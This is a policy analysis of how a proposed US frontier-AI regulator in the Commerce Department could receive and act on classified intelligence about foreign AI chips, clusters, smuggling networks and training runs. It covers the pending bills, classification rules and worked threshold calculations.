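# How a Civilian AI Safety Regulator Could Use Classified Intelligence on Foreign Computing Power

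## The proposed regulator and the rules of government secrecy

In the second half of 2026, members of the US Congress put forward several bills that would create a civilian regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Such a regulator would judge risks that depend partly on how many AI chips a rival state has, where they run, and what its laboratories are training. Much of what the US government knows about these things is classified and held by intelligence, defense and export-control agencies. Whether a regulator could obtain this information, and how it could lawfully use it, depends on the wording of the bills and on secrecy rules that predate the AI boom.

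Computing power, or compute, matters to regulators because it is the most measurable ingredient of a frontier model. Ideas and code can spread unseen, but a large training run needs a building full of specialized chips and enough electricity to run them for months. Analysts commonly express a mixed stock of chips as a number of "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100, which can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. Developers get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in one of the bills, takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips, but a cluster of that size is hard to hide completely, and very few companies can supply one.

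Security agencies watch foreign compute (AI chips, data centers and training runs outside the United States or under the control of foreign actors) for much the same reason. Compute limits what a rival can train, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to keep that limit low. Smuggling gets around these restrictions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, lawmakers in both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. A House Intelligence briefing was due the following week. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to also press the Commerce Department on its chip export decisions, amid reports that the department paused an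 investigation of suspected smuggling. The leading bills would put the AI regulator in that department.

### The bills as of December 2026

No such regulator exists yet. The closest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models under voluntary agreements. WilmerHale calls it by a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older abbreviation is still in use. The administration also runs a de facto licensing system for new models. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the administration had not published the system's framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to the document.

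Two versions of the FRONTIER Act are in circulation. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first on July 23, 2026, with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry lists it as H.R. 9925 and shows that it was referred to two House committees. The bill would bar states from imposing their own new obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Trahan has since released a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision, though Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan says the two are still talking.

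The other two proposals are newer. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) on November 19 and a discussion draft by early December.

The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft share a skeleton, in the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a regime for evaluating advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much the government does itself:

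- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations, which are private auditors.
- The MONITOR Act uses such auditors too, but no developer could release an advanced model without approval.
- The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards. It would also let CAISI require developers to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

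*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists national security among the things that unchecked AI threatens but does not mention classified information or the intelligence agencies. This omission is weak evidence of how the legislation would handle secrecy, because a press release for an outline leaves out most of what a statute would contain, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments. H.R. 9925 is better evidence because its drafters had to decide who sees what and when. The later bills may well treat secrets differently.

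### What H.R. 9925 provides on secrets

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private auditors. The Secretary of Commerce would hold the power to suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding.

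Classified material comes up once in 74 pages. When the Secretary notifies Congress of an emergency order, the notice must be unclassified as far as practicable but may include a classified annex, a secret part attached to a public document. The bill has no provision on security clearances, none on detailees (employees whom one agency lends to another for a time), and none on a channel from the intelligence community, the group of US agencies that collect and analyze foreign intelligence. Before issuing an order the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary and nobody else. The notices go to the House and Senate committees for commerce and for the judiciary. They do not go to the two intelligence committees, which is a little odd for documents that may have classified annexes. (The phrase "need to know" does appear in the bill, but it concerns access to the companies' own confidential reports.)

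The duties of openness are much more detailed. The table sets out the main ones and the protection that the bill attaches to each.

| What the regulator does | Who must see it | Protection for secrets in H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a rule | The public, through notice and comment | No exception of the bill's own |
| Reviews the compute threshold, at least every two years | The public: the decision and its basis go on a website | None |
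| Issues, renews or rescinds a final emergency order | The public | Redaction for national security, with a stated justification |
| Notifies Congress of an order, within 3 days | Four committees | Classified annex |
| Defends a provisional order at a hearing | The developer: "all information on which the Secretary relied" | None |

The hearing clause is the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. A developer under a provisional order has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order and must make all of that evidence available to the company. The permission to redact covers only the published order. So if the order rested on an intercepted message, the Secretary would have to show the company the message or defend the order without it.

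This could be an oversight or a deliberate safeguard for companies against orders based on evidence they cannot contest. The text is consistent with either, although the drafters plainly considered national security elsewhere. They allowed developers to redact their own reports to protect it, and to delay publishing a report on a model that they deploy confidentially for security reasons.

Under another clause, the emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An intelligence agency with evidence of such a risk would therefore have to bring it to the Secretary of Commerce.

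### Secrecy under Executive Order 13526

The rules for classified information come mainly from Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. It lets an official classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority". The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, and scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would plausibly do. Original classification authority belongs to the President, the Vice President, and the agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and some of them may delegate it.

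Far more people classify "derivatively". Anyone who copies, paraphrases or summarizes classified material has to carry its marking over into the new document. If an analyst at the regulator put one sentence from a Secret report into a memo on training thresholds, the paragraph containing it would be Secret, and so would the whole memo. The regulator would therefore accumulate classified files of its own, even if nobody there ever made an original decision to classify anything.

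The order sets three classification levels according to the harm expected from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. Disclosure often does more harm by revealing how the government learned a fact than by revealing the fact itself. In an invented example, the fact that a foreign data center holds 40,000 chips may not be very sensitive, but the fact that the count came from an employee of the firm that installed them would be.

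Compartments restrict access to intelligence separately from classification levels. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the intelligence community, oversees the compartment system. It protects the most sensitive intelligence, officially called sensitive compartmented information, which often comes from a single source or collection program. Even a reader with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for each compartment.

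Under the order, a person must meet three conditions to access any classified information. First, the head of an agency, or someone acting for the head, must have found the person eligible, a finding commonly called a clearance. Clearances can take months, which is a particular problem for an agency that starts with no staff. Second, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Third, the person must have a need to know, meaning that an executive-branch official has determined that he or she requires the specific information to perform, or help perform, a lawful and authorized government function.

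The need-to-know requirement may be a real obstacle for a new agency, because an agency's authorized functions come from its statute. H.R. 9925 lists what the Under Secretary must consider before raising the 10^26 threshold: advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of training, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned. Foreign compute is not on the list. An intelligence officer asked for figures on Chinese clusters could fairly ask what function they would serve. The Under Secretary could reply that advances in efficiency include those made abroad, but that would be an inference from the statute, when one sentence in it could have settled the matter. Evidence that someone has stolen an American model is an easier case, because the bill counts unauthorized access to a model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) as a critical safety incident and requires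 the Under Secretary to review developers' reports of such incidents.

Under the 2009 order, an agency that receives classified information may normally pass it to another agency without the originating agency's approval, provided that the new readers meet the three conditions of access. But if the originating agency marks a document "originator control" (ORCON), any further use or sharing requires its approval. An Under Secretary might read such a report and be unable to quote it to the department's own lawyers without first getting permission. The regulator could not remove this restriction by declassifying the report, because only the originating agency and a few officials above it can do that.

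The other rule is that compartmented intelligence may be read, stored and discussed only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), an accredited room or suite with controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and its own computer networks. Phones are not allowed inside. The requirements for ordinary Secret documents are looser, and they can be stored in an approved safe. But a regulator whose engineers work in ordinary offices on ordinary laptops could not receive the most sensitive reporting on foreign compute, even if they all had clearances.

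### Receiving intelligence and acting on it

The regulator therefore faces two problems that need separate remedies. It may be unable to receive the intelligence because its people lack clearances, a recognized need to know, a secure facility or the originator's consent. It may also be unable to act on the intelligence in public because the law requires it to give reasons and to show its evidence to people who have no right to see classified material.

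Fixing one of these gaps can leave the other in place. A regulator with many cleared engineers would still have to publish the basis for its compute threshold, and permission from Congress to rely on secret evidence would not help an agency that receives none. The gaps also affect different people. H.R. 9925 gives the emergency power to a cabinet secretary, who can expect to see highly classified material routinely, so the second gap is probably the wider one for emergency orders. The first gap is wider for the technical staff who would have to say whether a piece of intelligence makes sense.

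Not everyone would want both gaps closed. Intelligence agencies have reason to limit who reads their intelligence, since each additional reader increases the risk of losing a source. People who worry about secret government have reason to favor a law that bars officials from halting a company's work on evidence the company never sees.

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has access to an American developer's servers and is copying the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon. The agency tells the Secretary of Commerce, who wants the Under Secretary's engineers to check whether the account is technically plausible. Because of the first gap, the engineers may not get to read the report. If they do read it and find it convincing, the Secretary issues a provisional order that lets the developer continue only under specified security measures, which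 H.R. 9925 would allow if the Secretary judged the risk imminent and catastrophic. The developer asks for a hearing, and the Secretary needs the originating agency's permission to show the company how the government knows. If the agency refuses, the Secretary can defend the order with whatever unclassified evidence there is, or let it lapse by day 45.

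## What the government knows about foreign compute and who holds it

A senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had trained a new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia and that the company would probably remove technical traces of them before releasing the model. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

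The statement refers to a foreign cluster, a supply of banned chips and a rival's training run. The government has to learn about these in different ways, and it rarely discusses any of them so openly. Outsiders have to infer much of what the agencies know from how they usually work, court filings, leaks and presidential directives.

### Foreign clusters

A large data center is hard to hide from a satellite because it needs a big building, cooling equipment and a heavy power supply. Repeated photographs show how construction is going, and heat readings can indicate whether the machines are running. Imagery is therefore probably the government's main way of finding sites inside China.

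Analysts can learn little from photographs about the chips inside a site. They can estimate how much power the site draws, but that gives only a loose limit on its computing power. Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts, and each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, uses twice its rated power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each would need 1,400 watts and the site could run about 71,000 of them. A Blackwell B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, so the site could run only 50,000, but each does about 2.25 times the work of an H100. With B200s, the site would have the computing power of about 112,000 H100s, over 50% more, and would look the same from above.

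To learn which chips a facility holds, an agency needs a purchase record, an intercepted message or a person who has been inside. Inspections are a poor substitute in China. Visits to check on chipmaking tools there require the Chinese government's permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and are escorted, according to an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

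Outside China, the harder question is often who uses a cluster. The committee cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using the company Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, in a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion. It also cites reports that Alibaba trains its Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers. The chips in these data centers never enter China, and photographs and customs records would not show who logs in to them, though cloud contracts, ownership records or intercepted communications might.

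The government classifies such findings mainly to protect its methods, and even a photograph can reveal them. In August 2019 President Trump posted a picture of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and amateur satellite watchers soon identified the American satellite that took it.

### Smuggling networks

Intelligence on smuggling concerns companies, routes and payments, and much of it comes from records. The House committee lists a series of recent criminal cases, most of them still allegations when it reported:

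- Prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips through a front company, ALX Solutions. At least 21 shipments went through Singapore and Malaysia. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China that were not the stated buyers.
- In November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of using a Florida real estate company, Janford Realtor, to send chips to China via Malaysia and Thailand. Wire transfers of $3.89 million from China had financed the scheme.
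- In a case announced in December 2025 that involved at least $160 million in H100s and H200s, warehouse workers relabeled the chips with an invented brand name and declared them as "adapters". They took their instructions from a Chinese-language group chat.

A bank may notice a payment from someone other than the stated buyer, and investigators can find a group chat on a seized phone. But the committee does not explain how each case began, and any of them could have started with an intelligence agency's tip that never appeared in court.

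Criminal cases are a poor guide to the total because they cover only the networks that investigators caught, usually after the chips had gone. The committee itself calls enforcement largely reactive. Licensing records are also incomplete, because exporters don't apply for a license when nobody thinks they need one. For about a year from May 2025, a gap in the rules allowed chips to reach Chinese firms' overseas units. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, gives one supply-chain source's figure of hundreds of thousands of chips but calls the true number uncertain. Public estimates of smuggled chips have to deal with similar gaps in the data.

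Much of this material is secret but not classified. Banks' reports of suspicious activity are confidential by law, and so is evidence before a grand jury. Investigators also keep open cases secret so that suspects do not flee. A security clearance would not give a regulator's staff access to any of it.

Some enforcement work produces sensitive knowledge. For example, US authorities hide trackers in chip shipments, though only in selected shipments that are under investigation, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Reuters' August 2025 article *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, is typically involved. Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may also take part.

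In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers carried large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Agents sometimes install trackers with only administrative approval. At other times they ask a judge for a warrant, which makes the results easier to use as evidence in a criminal case. If a company is not a suspect, the government may get its consent or install the tracker without its knowledge.

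A tracker can show that a crate went to a particular warehouse in Malaysia and then on to China. It cannot show who will use the servers or for what, and it works only until someone finds it. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly inspect diverted servers for trackers. Smugglers may also leave the devices behind without meaning to. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes an alleged scheme in which dealers took servers apart, moved the hardware through customs under false pretenses and rebuilt the systems in China. A tracker in the original packaging would presumably have stopped at the first workshop. (Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of the "phantom" data centers in that account.)

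The tactic is now public, but the list of tracked shipments is not. Reuters could not determine how often agents use the devices or when they began using them for chips. If BIS told an AI regulator that a tracked shipment had reached a particular Chinese developer, and the regulator cited this in a published decision, the smugglers would know which route to abandon.

### Rival training runs

A regulator would most want to know how large a rival's training run is, what it is for and how well it is going, but these are also the hardest things to learn from outside.

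Scale is the easiest of them to estimate, because it depends roughly on the number of chips and how long they run. The 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would equal about 81,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their nominal speed, they would perform about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second and could reach the 10^26 threshold in H.R. 9925 in 36 days. But this assumes one developer uses the whole cluster for a single run. The same chips could be serving chatbot users or running many small experiments, and satellite images probably wouldn't show which.

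The government would probably need intercepted communications or a source inside the laboratory to learn the purpose of a training run. Developers often do not know how capable a model will be until they have trained and tested it, so even a perfectly placed source might only be able to report what they hope it will do. The official who spoke to Reuters about DeepSeek named the chip and the likely site but did not say how many chips were used, how long the run lasted or what the model could do. The official may have been holding details back, or the government may not have had them.

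American companies hold some of the information the government lacks. In January 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said that documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia showed the chipmaker giving DeepSeek extensive technical help (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). A supplier that helps tune a customer's software can learn a lot about how the customer trains its models. According to the committee, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It described this as distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer can tell from such server logs which abilities a rival wants to copy, but not whether the copying worked.

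Obtaining these company records did not require espionage, and a regulator with legal power over American developers might get some of them directly. Once a foreign model is public, the government can test it, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek V4. Secret intelligence matters most in the months before a release and for models that a developer never releases. Reports from that period are likely to be among the most tightly held, because few people know the details of an unfinished training run and a specific report could lead a foreign security service to its source.

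### The agencies that hold it

The table shows who in the government probably holds information on foreign compute. The methods in the second column are public, but the third column is inferred from them.

| Holder | Usual methods | Likely knowledge of foreign compute |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Human sources, analysis of all kinds of intelligence | Purpose and progress of training runs, true owners of front companies |
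| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepted communications | Dealings among laboratories, suppliers and smugglers |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) | Satellite and aerial imagery | Location, construction and power supply of clusters |
| Treasury's financial intelligence office | Bank reports, tracing of payments | Who pays for chips and through which companies |
| Energy Department | Technical experts at the national laboratories, its own intelligence office | What a cluster of a given kind could do |
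| BIS | License applications, company disclosures, end-use checks, investigations | Declared buyers and quantities, suspect customers |
| FBI, Homeland Security Investigations, Justice Department | Criminal investigations | Routes, seized messages, cooperating witnesses |

The NSA and the NGA belong to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The civilian departments of Treasury and Energy each have an office in the intelligence community, but Commerce does not.

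The Energy Department's role is the most speculative. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, notes that the department's laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and that three of them have classified facilities for nuclear weapons work. People who build such machines should be good at assessing someone else's from partial information, but it is not publicly known whether the department assigns them to study Chinese clusters.

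No single agency in the table can answer a regulator's questions. For the Inner Mongolia site, the NGA might have the photographs, Treasury records of the payments, and the NSA a conversation about delivery dates. Someone has to combine these and decide how confident to be, and the finished assessment usually carries the restrictions on each report.

### How intelligence reaches BIS

BIS has received intelligence on foreign compute for years, and the leading bills would put the new regulator in the same department. BIS's experience is therefore the closest available guide to what the regulator could expect.

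Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, describes the present arrangement as ad hoc in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025). Chung writes that BIS gets one-off reports through emails, phone calls and "readbooks" (folders of reading compiled for an official). It also receives assessments of violations that have already happened. BIS has an Information Triage Unit, which reviews information from all sources on foreign customers, but Chung finds such units scarce and underused. Teams working on a particular company bring in intelligence staff but disband when the case ends.

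The Export Enforcement Coordination Center was supposed to improve enforcement across the government, but in Chung's account it mostly keeps agencies from interfering with one another's cases. BIS is also short of secure rooms and classified workstations, so its staff would struggle to use a steady stream of highly classified reports even if it received one.

Chung argues for closer ties, including lending intelligence officers to BIS, so he has reason to stress what is missing. But he also attributes some delay to a cause that has little to do with BIS, the long-standing US rule against spying on foreign companies to benefit American ones. Studying a foreign company's AI chips for national security reasons is legitimate, yet that purpose can be hard to distinguish from commercial benefit when the findings go to a department whose job includes promoting American exports. Chung says this uncertainty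 makes intelligence agencies slow to commit people to export control work.

The Megaspeed affair is a recent example of intelligence arriving as a single document. *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in roughly two years. After newspaper reports about the company in October 2025, the Office of Senator Cotton published a letter asking Commerce to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to US chip companies.

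About seven months later, before President Trump's trip to China in mid-May 2026, the administration sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a highly classified memo, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. The memo warned about the relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese agent. It drew on surveillance of her and on an investigation of chip smuggling at Megaspeed. On May 14, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

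The evidence does not show that Commerce ignored the warning. Some of the export approvals predated the memo, and it is unclear whether the officials who handle licenses ever saw it. The second point matters more for a future regulator, because a memo addressed to a cabinet secretary can stay in the secretary's office, especially if its classification keeps most of the department from reading it.

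Other departments had apparently drawn their own conclusions about Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative had for months favored blacklisting the company. "But Commerce has the pin," he added, according to Raw Story's *GOP lawmakers zero in on Lutnick as classified memo raises explosive questions* (2026). The decision belonged to Commerce whatever the others concluded, so better intelligence might not have changed the outcome.

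Commerce had also been investigating Megaspeed. According to Raw Story's account of *New York Times* reporting, that investigation moved abruptly to the Justice Department soon after Nvidia's top lawyer began asking about it. If prosecutors take such a case to a grand jury, secrecy rules could keep an AI regulator from seeing parts of the file, even though the investigation began in the regulator's own department.

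### NSPM-11 and the place of Commerce

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued a directive on AI in national security that could add to the supply of intelligence. In section 4(e) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered the DNI to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" across the "AI technology stack". The memorandum defines that phrase to include chips, servers, networking, cloud services, training data, models and applications. The order plainly covers foreign clusters and rival models. The memorandum does not mention smuggling, but intelligence about chips would naturally include how they travel.

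Section 4(e) also covers foreign uses of AI, and foreign AI governance and policies. It ends with a condition that the subject must pose a threat to US national security, economic security and strategic competitiveness. The grammar leaves it unclear whether this condition applies to everything on the list or only to the last items. Either reading would cover a large Chinese training run. But a safety regulator might also want to know about an accident-prone laboratory in a friendly country, and an agency could decline to collect on it if the condition applies to the whole list.

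Setting an intelligence priority does not by itself produce regular reports. Many of the memorandum's other tasks have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, but section 4(e) has no deadline and provides no dedicated funding. Agencies rank their targets in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which is classified, so outsiders cannot check how high foreign compute now ranks.

The memorandum has 15 addressees, from the Secretary of State to the Director of the Office of Personnel Management, but the Secretary of Commerce is not among them. Horizon observes that the text never mentions Commerce and gives BIS no task. The President told the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the DNI's findings with allies, as appropriate. The document therefore provides for passing this intelligence to foreign governments but not to the department that controls chip exports.

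Despite the omission, intelligence agencies may still send Commerce reports, and BIS could fall under the memorandum's definition of the "national security enterprise", which includes other agencies that serve a national security role. But Commerce has no provision in the memorandum to cite when an agency is reluctant to share. A new regulator inside the department would start with the same disadvantage unless its statute gave it its own claim to intelligence.

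Commerce has since expanded its role by other means. Horizon reports that within weeks of the memorandum, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. In November it issued a rule on overseas data centers. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places new restrictions on exports of advanced chips to overseas data centers that remotely supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns or controls them. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company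 with US headquarters or a US parent and certain reporting conditions are met.

The applications and reports should tell BIS about many foreign clusters without any need for intelligence collection. Because the information comes from companies, it will normally be confidential business information rather than classified intelligence, and engineers without clearances could read it if the law let BIS share it with them. It will reveal little about clusters that smugglers have supplied inside China, and its accuracy will depend on companies that may not know, or may prefer not to know, who their customers are. BIS may also be growing more distant from those companies. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) finds that Commerce is putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry.

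## Which safety decisions depend on foreign intelligence

A report on foreign compute is useful to a regulator only if some plausible finding would change the regulator's decision. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If an official would approve a model whatever the report contained, the report has no value for that decision, however accurate it is. The law must also allow the regulator to consider the foreign fact, and the report must be early and precise enough to favor one choice over another.

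### Setting a compute threshold

The number of chips in China should have almost no effect on where the United States sets a compute threshold for its own developers. The threshold roughly identifies models that might be dangerous, and an American model trained with 10^26 operations can do the same things whether or not a Chinese laboratory has trained a bigger one.

Intelligence about foreign algorithms could matter more. Suppose it showed that a foreign laboratory had trained a model with dangerous biological skills using only 3 × 10^25 operations. American developers might soon find the same method, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would then exclude models that it should cover. The House bill, H.R. 9925, lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold by regulation but gives no power to lower it, so the intelligence could at most prevent an increase.

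The schedule is also slow. Reviews follow a two-year cycle, and a new threshold then takes effect at least 180 days after publication. The few months' notice that secret intelligence might give of a foreign model is therefore of little use here.

### Approving or delaying a model

For approvals, the wording of the law matters more than the quality of the intelligence. Under H.R. 9925, the "imminent catastrophic risk" that justifies an emergency order must come from the developer's own model. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Neither test mentions foreign competitors. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement might leave more room to consider them, since the agency would have to rule on every advanced model and most applicants would probably bring up China.

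Two definitions in H.R. 9925 could still make foreign rivals relevant to a safety decision. The first treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "benefits", so an assessor could count staying ahead of China as one. But the assessors would be private auditors, who are even less likely than the regulator's engineers to see classified reports.

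Under the other definition, a model's help with a biological or cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available". If a Chinese developer had already published a model that gave the same help, an American company could argue that its own model fell outside the definition. A neighboring clause seems to conflict with this argument, because its exception for public information doesn't cover information from other AI models. Classified intelligence would matter here only if the foreign model had not yet been released.

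Companies have a commercial reason to make such arguments. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that competition may push developers to release models that cross their own risk thresholds, because rivals, including Chinese ones, may release similar models anyway. It suggests that CAISI give developers guidance. In its April 2025 safety policy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

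### An invented case: 100,000 chips for 90 days

The following case is invented. Analysts report that a foreign laboratory has used a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents for a single training run of 90 days. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40 percent utilization (the share of a chip's nominal speed that the developer gets in practice), the run comes to

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

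The analysts think the cluster holds between 50,000 and 200,000 chips and that utilization was between 25 and 50 percent. The table gives the total for each combination of chip count and utilization, in units of 10^26 operations.

| Chips | 25% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

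The lowest figure falls just short of the 10^26 threshold in H.R. 9925, and the highest is eight times as large. Uncertainty about the chip count accounts for a factor of four and uncertainty about utilization for a factor of two, so a reliable purchase record would narrow the range more than a source who knew how well the software ran. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, roughly the rate that the research group Epoch AI has estimated, the two ends of the range are 18 months of growth apart.

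Real estimates can rest on similarly indirect evidence. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese companies were probably building supercomputers that US export rules forbade. Its evidence included a $16 billion order for about 1.3 million Nvidia H20 chips. To stay within the rules, the buyers would have needed around 500 data centers with fewer than about 2,700 chips each, which IFP thought unlikely because AI data centers benefit so much from scale. IFP also calculated that Tencent, one of the buyers, would have needed at least four months to train an earlier model on a cluster of legal size, though Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took. The inference that a large cluster was likely is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the cluster's size.

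Now suppose an American developer wants to release a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. Tests show that it could help criminals break into hospital networks, and the regulator's engineers want to hold it back for 90 days while the company improves its safeguards. The company objects that the foreign laboratory will have an equal model before the 90 days are over. The foreign run used a quarter as much compute as the company's on the low estimate and almost twice as much on the high estimate. The regulator therefore cannot tell from the report whether the company is right, even before accounting for differences in algorithms and data.

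Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what else is at stake. Let H be the harm that the delay would prevent if no other model could do the same damage. Let s be the share of that harm that would happen anyway because criminals could use the foreign model instead, and let C be the cost of the delay, including any loss of the American lead. A regulator that may weigh all of these should delay the model when

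H × (1 − s) > C.

If H is 10 and C is 4, in the same arbitrary units, delay is the better choice as long as s is below 0.6. If H rises to 100, delay is better unless s exceeds 0.96. If H is 3, the regulator should approve the model even if the foreign laboratory has nothing. Better intelligence about s could therefore change the decision only in intermediate cases. A regulator whose law allows it to consider only the hazard of the model under review would ignore s.

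Even in the middling cases, compute is a poor guide to s. Criminals benefit from a foreign model only if they can get access to it, so s depends mostly on whether the laboratory plans to publish the model or sell access to it. If the laboratory reserves a very powerful model for its own government, s is close to zero. American officials might then worry more about the lead and put C at 7, but with H at 10 they should still delay. Knowing the laboratory's release plans is therefore more useful than knowing that the training run used exactly 7.8 × 10^26 operations.

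The regulator might also avoid the dilemma by restricting who can use the model. An emergency order under H.R. 9925 can cover particular users or purposes, so if the risk was grave and imminent enough for an order, the Secretary could let hospital security teams use the model and keep it from everyone else for 90 days. This would be sensible if the foreign laboratory is close, because the defenders need a head start, and also if it is far behind, because little is lost by restricting the release.

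### Setting security standards against theft

A developer can protect model weights from ordinary criminals with good commercial practice, but protecting them from a state's intelligence service may take specially built facilities, vetted staff and years of engineering. The regulator would therefore have to decide which models justify the expense. H.R. 9925 would have the Under Secretary set and annually review minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which must cover the security of weights.

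Much of the case for strict security standards is already public. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, writes that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI laboratories. He cites a Gladstone AI report on attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000 and on a method for reconstructing a small model's architecture from the power its hardware consumes. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centers and security clearances for staff. He sorts models into tiers by what they can do, such as making decisions on their own and planning strategically, so a regulator could adopt the tiers without classified intelligence.

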